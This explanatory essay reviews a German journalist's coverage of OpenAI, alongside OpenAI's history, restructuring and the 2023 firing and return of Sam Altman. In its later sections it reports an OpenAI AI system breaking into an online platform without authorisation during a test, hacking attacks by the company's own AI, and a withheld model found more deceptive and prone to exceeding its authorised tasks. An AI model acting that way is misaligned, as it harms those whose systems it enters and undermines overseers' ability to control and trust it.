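# Jakob von Lindern's Zeit Online coverage of OpenAI, ChatGPT and Sam Altman

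## Who Jakob von Lindern is and what the coverage consists of

Jakob von Lindern is a German journalist who writes about technology companies and artificial intelligence for Zeit Online, the news site of the weekly newspaper Die Zeit. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have been among the biggest subjects on that beat since late 2022. The extent of von Lindern's own coverage of the company is hard to determine because the few articles that circulate in English mention OpenAI only in passing or, judging by their headlines, are about something else. Any fuller coverage would be in Zeit Online's German archive.

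### Career

The fullest account of von Lindern's career is the author note *Jakob Von Lindern* on Worldcrunch, a site that publishes English translations from Die Zeit and other newspapers. Von Lindern first tried journalism around 2005, at the regional daily Nordbayerischer Kurier, then studied economics and political science in Cologne and Istanbul while training at the Cologne School of Journalism. Von Lindern later spent five years in the school's management, responsible for digital training. As a freelancer, von Lindern wrote for the business daily Handelsblatt, the technology magazine t3n and Die Zeit, mostly about how the internet is changing the world. Much of this work was done with colleagues from a journalists' office called JP4.

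According to the same note, von Lindern started at Zeit Online in March 2021, was acting department head from January to November 2023, and has been deputy head since then. A second author note at Worldcrunch gives March 2025 as the start "with ZEIT". The earlier date is much more likely because it fits the positions von Lindern held in 2023. The later date has no such supporting detail and could be a one-digit error. It might conceivably mark a move from the website to the newspaper, but according to the first note, von Lindern has worked at Zeit Online without a break.

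Neither note names the department, but it is almost certainly the digital one. In Worldcrunch's *Between AI Doomers and Smart Glass Optimists*, von Lindern relays gossip from the internal chat of "Die Zeit's digital department" and mentions a colleague there, Henrik Oerding. Lisa Hegemann heads that department, according to the programme note for *Geht da noch was?*, a Die Zeit podcast she co-hosts, so "deputy head" would make von Lindern her deputy. The department's name may have varied, since an undated author note, Beltz's *Sven Stockrahm*, describes Stockrahm as deputy head of a joint "knowledge and digital section" at Zeit Online.

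Von Lindern was acting head of the desk for most of 2023, from about a month after ChatGPT's launch until the month OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and then stepped back to deputy. Someone running a desk usually has a say in which stories it pursues and who writes them, so von Lindern probably influenced Zeit Online's reporting on OpenAI that year beyond any articles of their own. Bylines don't show that influence, so an unsigned report or one by a colleague is not evidence of what von Lindern thought.

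### The traceable articles

Worldcrunch's two author notes lead to three articles, all from 2025. "Signal To Ukraine? Inside Europe's Rush For A Starlink Alternative", which von Lindern wrote with Meike Laaff, appeared in translation on March 10. "German Craft Meets AI: The Hamburg Startup Changing Manual Labor", under von Lindern's name alone, followed on November 13. Worldcrunch lists both with only a headline, byline and date. The headlines suggest that the first is about satellite internet and the second about AI in the manual trades, but they don't show whether either is a news report, an analysis or a commentary, or whether the Hamburg story mentions OpenAI's software.

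The remaining article, the one with the department gossip, dates from the week after Meta's Connect conference of September 2025. The evidence that von Lindern wrote it is a teaser on von Lindern's second author page that matches its contents. Half of the article covers Meta's new smart glasses, and the other half covers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and Nate Soares, who directs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, argue that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Worldcrunch labels the article "Analysis", but it reads more like a personal column because von Lindern writes in the first person, reproduces an emoji sent to Oerding and admits to having only skimmed the book.

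OpenAI, ChatGPT and Altman each get about a sentence. Von Lindern writes that Meta's Llama model has fallen behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that ChatGPT's arrival brought a fear of AI that had circulated among researchers for decades back into mainstream debate. He also writes that Altman credits Yudkowsky as a major influence. Only this last remark bears on OpenAI's internal conflicts, because it connects the head of the company to the man who now argues most loudly against building what the company wants to build, but von Lindern doesn't develop the point.

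Von Lindern mentions long conversations over the years with Yudkowsky and people who share his worries, but does not say whether Zeit Online published any of them as interviews. An undated WeAreDevelopers speaker profile, *Jakob von Lindern*, describes him as leading stage discussions for Zeit Online on how people and AI can work together, especially in the workplace. It mentions neither OpenAI nor Altman.

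The traceable record contains no article, interview or podcast episode by von Lindern that is mainly about OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Worldcrunch picks articles for readers outside Germany, who could get OpenAI news in English anyway, so a piece on a European Starlink rival or a Hamburg startup is a more obvious choice for translation. All three articles also date from 2025, well after ChatGPT's launch and Altman's dismissal, so they don't show how von Lindern covered either event at the time.

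Another weakness of the one relevant text is that its English wording is a translator's. The translation looks hasty in places (the last sentence is missing a verb), so it would be unwise to conclude much from a single adjective.

### OpenAI's purpose and structure up to 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Altman thought AI was too dangerous to leave to Google, according to the programme note for *Die OpenAI Story* (2026), a podcast series from the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk. OpenAI's stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and the founders promised to build it safely and for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI later explained its reasoning on a web page about its structure, which a German-speaking forum user, Haven5341, quoted in November 2023. The founders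 had seen no clear path to such a project in the public sector, so they pursued it privately and promised to publish research and data where they thought it safe. They expected the work to be expensive and set a target of $1 billion in donation commitments at launch, but received only about $130.5 million over the years. OpenAI concluded that donations would never keep up with the cost of computing power and skilled staff.

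OpenAI responded in 2019 by creating a capped-profit subsidiary, which could sell shares to investors and give them to employees but limited what either group could earn. The nonprofit's board continued to govern everything OpenAI did, and the subsidiary's operating agreement, which applied to every investor and employee, put the mission first. This is OpenAI's own account, which presents the change as a way of protecting the original purpose. On paper, the board could dismiss the chief executive. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a Platformer newsletter article from November 2023, notes that the company's charter gave Helen Toner, one of the directors, the power to halt the work on AGI (presumably together with her fellow directors). The arrangement was easy to miss from outside. In the forum thread where Haven5341 posted the passage, another user asked in disbelief whether OpenAI was really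 a nonprofit.

A company built like this gives a reporter several possible stories. "Framing" is the choice of which conflict, cause and actors to put at the centre, and two accounts of Altman's dismissal framed it differently. Milmo (2023), in *Disrupted Figurehead's exit plunges AI sector into chaos*, opened with the loss of a famous leader and the shock to Silicon Valley, and quoted the board's complaint that Altman "was not consistently candid". An opinion piece in Scientific American, *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, focused on the nonprofit structure and called it "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Both accounts fit the same events, but the second would leave readers thinking about ownership rather than about a man and an industry.

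Von Lindern's analysis of Meta, translated by Worldcrunch, contains a smaller example of the same thing. He writes that many in the industry rank Meta in the second tier, which may be fair if the contest is to build a superintelligence. But when it comes to how people will use AI from day to day, he considers Meta "right at the forefront", and he therefore devotes half the column to its glasses.

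## ChatGPT's launch and OpenAI's commercial turn

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Almost three years later, in the column on Meta, von Lindern remarked that it had revived an old fear of AI, which is his only traceable comment on its effect. Two public warnings in the months after the launch support his remark. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In May Altman himself signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

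The remark is about public attention and doesn't show whether von Lindern thought the fear was justified or whether he thought ChatGPT was any good. Coverage of the chatbot can easily confuse three questions: whether the product works, whether it is harming people now, and whether more capable successors could be dangerous. A chatbot that invents court rulings is a poor product and may hurt someone who trusts it, but its mistakes are weak evidence either way about whether a system built ten years later would be dangerous. Von Lindern's column seems to deal mainly with usefulness and future danger. Worldcrunch's one-sentence teaser for it doesn't mention harm to current users, although the wording may be the translator's or an editor's.

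### The early numbers and an early judgement

ChatGPT had a million users after five days and, by an outside estimate, about 100 million in January 2023. TikTok had needed nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram about two and a half years. The comparison makes ChatGPT's growth look slightly more impressive than it was, since anyone with a browser could try it for free without persuading their friends to join. The user counts are evidence that a great many people were curious, but they don't measure how many got a correct answer.

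In December 2022, Altman wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT was very limited but good enough at some things to give a misleading impression of greatness, and that it would be a mistake to rely on it for anything important. This was a fair description of the first version, which stated falsehoods as fluently as facts. But in a June 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, and for increasingly important tasks.

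In the same post, Altman claims that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who has ever lived. The technology news site heise online put the claim in the headline of its report *Altman* without that qualifier. The claim is hard to test either way, because Altman doesn't say what kind of power he means. heise online joked that the world was still standing after widespread ChatGPT outages a few hours earlier. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that nobody can do without the chatbot, but we can't learn much from an outage about what the model can do when it is running.

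Altman also warned in the post that a small flaw in the model's behaviour, multiplied across hundreds of millions of users, could do a great deal of damage. On this view, ChatGPT could already be dangerous because of its reach, even without becoming superintelligent. *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, a critical profile of Altman in The Common Reader, includes an example that doesn't require the model to malfunction. In an interview with the comedian Theo Von, Altman said that OpenAI could make ChatGPT favour one political candidate over another: "We totally could. I mean, we don't".

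### Altman's case for releasing early

Altman thought the first ChatGPT unfit for anything important, but he told The Atlantic that he had no regrets about releasing it and considered the release a public service (*Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*, 2023). He said OpenAI could have worked on the technology behind closed doors for another five years and then shown the world something "jaw-dropping". But the public would have had no chance to prepare for the shock, an outcome he found "deeply unpleasant to imagine". In his view, people need time to get used to sharing the planet with a powerful new intelligence before it changes their work and relationships, and releasing ChatGPT gave them advance warning.

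The argument uses a weak product to warn about the expected power of later systems. It also assumes that those systems are coming whether or not OpenAI releases anything. The Common Reader identifies this assumption, writing that Altman sees what many people call recklessness as a reckoning with inevitable progress, and treats the damage along the way as the "contact with reality" from which the technology learns.

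The main question is whether releasing ChatGPT sped up the development of powerful AI. In February 2023, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft built an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, within a day of each other. If ChatGPT made competitors hurry, it warned the public about powerful AI but also brought that AI closer. Altman's case holds only if the warning helped people more than the race harmed them, and nobody has a good way of measuring that. His account of the motive is also incomplete, because the release was the best advertisement OpenAI ever had, which would have been a reason to release ChatGPT even if it had not worked as a warning.

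### Microsoft's money

The headline of Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* describes Altman as having built the technology "with billions from Microsoft". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, the year OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary, and in January 2023 announced a further multiyear investment, which news reports put at about $10 billion. Much of this money paid for computing in Microsoft's own data centres. In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its products and was entitled to a share of the profits.

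This fits OpenAI's own explanation that it turned commercial because of its costs. But needing money doesn't rule out a change of purpose, since a laboratory that sells products to fund research may, after some years, choose its research according to what sells. It is hard to tell from outside whether this has happened, because popular products use up computing power as well as helping to pay for it, so each new success becomes a reason to raise more capital.

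By 2025 OpenAI looked much like any other large technology company. Stratechery, a newsletter about the business of technology, published two long interviews with Altman that year. The introduction to the first, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company*, notes that OpenAI was still a startup, so there was no real data about its business. Stratechery nevertheless treated the interview like one with the head of a listed company. Seven months later, *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* noted that OpenAI had since released GPT-5, launched a popular app for AI-generated video called Sora, and announced a huge expansion of computing capacity with partners including Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle.

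Sora makes it harder to explain OpenAI's commercial turn by computing costs alone, because a feed of amusing videos is some distance from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Altman responded to this criticism on X in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort went into AGI, but that it was also nice to show people new products, make them smile and perhaps earn some money towards the computing bill. He recalled that people had asked much the same about ChatGPT when it came out. The comparison has some force because ChatGPT did turn out to pay for research, but that doesn't mean every popular app will.

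### The restructuring of 2025

The cap on investors' returns was the part of OpenAI's old structure least suited to raising this much money. In a letter to staff in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though a single organisation might dominate the development of AGI, but no longer did now that many companies were working on it. He also wrote that making OpenAI's services available to all of humanity would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually take trillions.

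OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The capped-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, an American company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, and its investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors owned the rest. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

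Altman's letter supports two explanations for the change, a need for money and a new purpose. He mentions the sums OpenAI needs, but he also points to the many competing companies, which bears on what OpenAI is for. The founders justified the nonprofit partly by the danger of one company controlling AGI, and limiting the profits of a company that might end up with most of the world's wealth is an understandable precaution. Altman argues that competition has removed that danger, but the profit cap is gone even if he is wrong.

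In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he regarded adverts as a last resort for OpenAI's business. On 24 August 2026 Bergt (2026) reported in *Neuerung bei ChatGPT*, for the Berlin daily taz, that ChatGPT would start showing adverts that week, and described them as a further source of income for OpenAI. The company had begun testing adverts in the United States earlier that year, so this was presumably the start for Germany. The adverts are hard to reconcile with Altman's remark unless OpenAI had by then run out of other options.

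### From calling for regulation to complaining about it

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The Common Reader describes the same shift, saying that Altman used to stress the need for regulation but now deplores "what the EU is doing with AI regulation" and points out that OpenAI can launch new models elsewhere "well before" it can launch them in the EU.

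Altman plainly reversed his position on licensing, but his position on Europe changed less than the profile suggests. In the same month as his first Senate appearance, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, the bloc's main law on the technology. He withdrew the threat within days. At the time, he was asking for rules on future systems that might be dangerous while objecting to rules on the products he was already selling. Someone could hold both positions honestly, though they were also the ones that would cost OpenAI least in the short run.

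Events in 2026 made it harder to separate present products from future dangers. In September, taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that, after years of calls by others to slow the development of AI, a series of incidents had led some of the industry's own entrepreneurs to take first steps in that direction. On 17 November, taz's *Unabsichtlicher Hackerangriff* ("Unintentional hacker attack", 2026) reported that California was suing OpenAI because one of its AI systems had broken into an online platform without authorisation during a test. The break-in is a harm that has already happened, and it is also a small example of what people worried about later systems fear, an AI doing something nobody had authorised.

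## The firing and return of Sam Altman, and safety against commerce as its explanation

On Friday 17 November 2023, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race. Around noon he joined a video call, expecting only Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, but found the nonprofit board's three independent directors there too, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprinted New York Times report. The four dismissed him as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. Brockman resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company until Sunday night, when the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research unit. Almost all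 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday, when it was already 22 November in Germany, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever and two of the independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, while the third, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on the board.

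None of von Lindern's traceable articles deals with the week of Altman's firing and return. In other coverage, most readers met the safety-against-commerce explanation, which describes a struggle between people worried about AI's dangers and people pressing for products and revenue. It consists of three claims: that the directors thought OpenAI's products were advancing faster than its safety work, that they dismissed Altman for this reason, and that his return was a victory for commerce. There is no basis for attributing any of these claims to von Lindern. They are also best considered separately, because the directors could easily have been worried about safety and still have dismissed Altman for another reason.

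Several outlets explained the firing as a conflict between safety and commerce before there was much evidence for it. On 18 November De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, reported that some employees saw Altman's push to make OpenAI the leading AI business as a betrayal of its mission. The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* described a struggle between the nonprofit's roots and the push to commercialise, but conceded that the board had been vague about its reasons. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* went further and called the affair a "religious schism". The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* said the reasons were unclear and reported two rumours, one about Altman's side projects and the other about commercial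 haste, but its headline only makes sense if the rumour about haste is true.

Two German outlets were more cautious. ComputerBase's *Neuer OpenAI-Verwaltungsrat*, an undated report on the new board, stated in its headline that the reason for the dismissal was still unclear. A reader guessed in the comments that it had been about control rather than money. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, called the crisis "shrouded in speculation" and quoted the digital rights activist Fanny Hidvegi on the concentration of power among a few corporate leaders. If that concentration is the problem, it matters less which side won, because a few people would have been making the decisions either way.

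### The directors' worries about safety

There is good evidence that Sutskever and Toner were worried about safety. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking told the New York Times that he increasingly believed OpenAI's technology could be dangerous and that Altman was paying too little attention to the risk, according to *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman’s Ouster at OpenAI* (2023). Since July 2023, Sutskever had also co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

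Toner worked at a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. In October 2023 she and several colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. They argued that by holding back its own chatbot, Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off elsewhere. This directly challenged Altman's case for releasing early. Altman complained to Toner that the paper would hurt OpenAI while American regulators were investigating the company.

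It's less clear what the other two thought at the time. McCauley has since spoken out together with Toner, but D'Angelo has said very little in public about his vote. The directors' beliefs are also a separate matter from the state of OpenAI's safety work. Altman's defenders have cited the roughly six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 before its release as evidence against the directors, but a director could know about that testing and still reasonably worry about the next product, especially if she didn't trust what the chief executive told her about the testing.

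### The reason for the dismissal

The board explained the firing as a matter of trust. In a statement quoted in the blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), the directors said that Altman's lack of consistent candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They gave no examples and did not mention safety. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) called the dismissal a surprise coup and quoted the board as finding Altman "less than candid". That phrase could describe one evasive answer, so it omits the pattern alleged in "not consistently candid".

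People close to the board denied at once that safety had been the issue. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff the next day that the decision followed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board and had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Lightcap was on Altman's side, so his statement is weak evidence. Shear is a better witness because the directors had just chosen him and he was known to be worried about advanced AI. He wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he would not have taken the job without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models. That support is hard to reconcile with the idea that the board wanted to stop the company selling products.

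Open Magazine's *A Dramatic Moment in the AI Revolution* noted that Altman had reportedly accepted an internal investigation of his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. These findings don't settle the matter, because the directors who commissioned the review had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their conclusions.

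Two months later, Toner gave a different picture on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and had sometimes lied to it. Some of her examples had little to do with safety, such as Altman's failure to tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. The directors also learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But she added that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an inside account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who describes a similar case. Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review by the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he told her that he had said no such thing.

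Sutskever had been collecting similar complaints. In the autumn of 2023 he sent fellow directors about seventy pages of internal messages, personnel documents and commentary, set to disappear after reading, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. He alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about safety protocols. The first item in a list of Altman's habits was "Lying". Sutskever also told a director that he didn't think Altman should have his "finger on the button", a safety concern about Altman's character rather than any particular product.

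Sutskever answered questions about this material in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. His account was more complicated than the story of a board standing up to greed, which would have helped Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence had come from Murati, and he had not checked some of the stories with the people they were about. He had also waited to act until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

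This last detail supports the ComputerBase reader's suspicion of a fight over control. The directors had been arguing for months about who should fill the board's vacant seats, and Altman tried to have Toner removed after the quarrel over her paper. Directors who doubted Altman therefore had reason to think they might soon be outvoted. That would explain the haste of the dismissal, and perhaps some of the secrecy, better than sudden alarm about a product would.

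The American technology journalist Kara Swisher has objected that the choice between safety and commerce is a false one, although on the evening of the dismissal she cited sources who described roughly that conflict. Her objection seems right about the motive. OpenAI's directors were supposed to judge whether the company's work was safe, and they had come to believe that Altman was misleading them about things they needed to know, some of which concerned safety. They might well have kept an equally commercial chief executive whom they trusted. Safety probably mattered to the decision, but mainly because it made dishonesty so serious. The press account leaves the dishonesty out or treats it as a pretext.

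### Whether commerce won

The Japan Times (2023) called Altman's return "very, very good for Microsoft". The German technology site Basic Thinking reported that Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board about a week later. Ann Skeet argued in a Fortune commentary that the directors had made the right choice, and that their defeat showed the battle between AI profits and ethics to be "no contest".

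Microsoft's interests were less obvious than this suggests. If Altman and most of the staff had joined it, Microsoft would have had OpenAI's people without dealing with OpenAI's charity. It still accepted Altman's return, presumably because keeping its existing partner intact was less trouble than rebuilding a laboratory. The observer seat it gained was minor, and Microsoft gave it up in July 2024.

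The employees' threat to leave did more than Microsoft's wishes to bring Altman back. The German post *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?* (the year in the title is wrong) quotes Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, who put the share who threatened to quit at more than 95 per cent. Many of them had a commercial motive, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. But some were surely loyal to Altman, and others were angry that nobody would tell them what he had done. Newton thought the directors had overreached and struggled to communicate their position. They never gave employees a reason for the dismissal strong enough to outweigh the loss of a large payout.

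Whatever their reasons, the staff showed that the board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive meant little if they could leave with him. The strongest evidence that safety then became a lower priority came six months later, in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

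OpenAI's behaviour in the autumn of 2026 is harder to explain as a victory of commerce over safety. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. If commerce had simply won in 2023, one would expect OpenAI to have released the model and dealt with complaints afterwards.

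But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had particular reason to avoid one that autumn. In October it announced plans to train its most capable models without internet access, having already tightened its safety measures after hacking attacks by its own AI (*Nach Hacks*, Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, 2026). In November California sued over the break-in that taz covered. Caution and self-interest both favored holding the model back, so the decision is weak evidence of which OpenAI would choose if they conflicted. The delay was also not very long, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI, November 2026). Still, it gave up a planned flagship release because of its own tests, which is more than its harshest critics would have predicted.

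In the same autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026), the company says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

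The case resembles that of November 2023, except that directors worried about safety then accused the chief executive of a lack of candour, whereas now the company was accusing its safety researchers of mishandling information. Both times, outsiders had to guess whether an accusation about trust stemmed from a disagreement about safety. If the researchers are right, OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its tests but won't tolerate staff who talk too freely to the people checking those tests. This would be a worse sign than one hasty release, because outside checks are most useful when a company's own judgement is wrong. If OpenAI is right, three employees broke a confidentiality rule, and the case reveals little about who won in 2023.

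Altman clearly won in 2023, and the directors known to be most worried about safety lost their seats. The claim that commerce won is true of much that followed, including the removal of the cap on investors' returns in 2025. But it wrongly implies that the conflict between safety and commerce was settled that week. OpenAI was still making costly decisions about it three years later.

### Products and danger in von Lindern's column on Meta

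Von Lindern comes closest to this subject in his September 2025 column on Meta's smart glasses and Yudkowsky's book. He discusses both products and danger, but doesn't set them against each other as the press did with OpenAI. He likes the glasses and admits to some envy of his colleague Oerding, who had already tried them on. One model can show subtitles during a conversation, and its wristband picks up electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. But he also asks whether people want to be "constantly sending everything we see" to an American corporation's servers, which is an ordinary privacy worry about the product itself and doesn't depend on superintelligence.

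Von Lindern also describes ties between the people who fear AI and the industry that builds it. He notes that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit, a conference on superintelligent machines, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. He also connects Yudkowsky with Altman and with the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI division. If the people building AI and the people warning against it have known and influenced each other for twenty years, it is harder to sort them into two camps. Altman belongs to both, since he signed a warning about extinction six months before directors who shared that fear dismissed him.

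Von Lindern writes that the "doomers" have not really persuaded him. He leans towards the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" that could change society as the steam engine and electricity did, rather than an alien form of life. He leaves open whether Yudkowsky's book might still persuade him. Given these views, he would probably consider the danger of extinction a weak reason to dismiss a chief executive. He might still think that a board is entitled to honest answers, but he gives no hint in the column of what he thought of the directors.

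Some of the contrast between products and danger comes from the English presentation. Worldcrunch writes in its one-sentence teaser that Meta is betting on everyday tools "while doomsayers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky" warn of the end. The column doesn't draw this contrast and covers the two subjects as separate items under separate headings. Von Lindern also puts the nickname "doomers" in quotation marks and explains it. A Worldcrunch pull quote about machines pursuing strange priorities until humanity is extinct omits the attribution to Yudkowsky and Soares, so a hurried reader could take it for von Lindern's own prediction.

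The text may also contain a slip. In the English version, Yudkowsky "introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg", who later founded DeepMind, which implies that the two were strangers. They already knew each other, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who soon became one of their first investors. The end of the sentence probably went missing between the German original and the English version.
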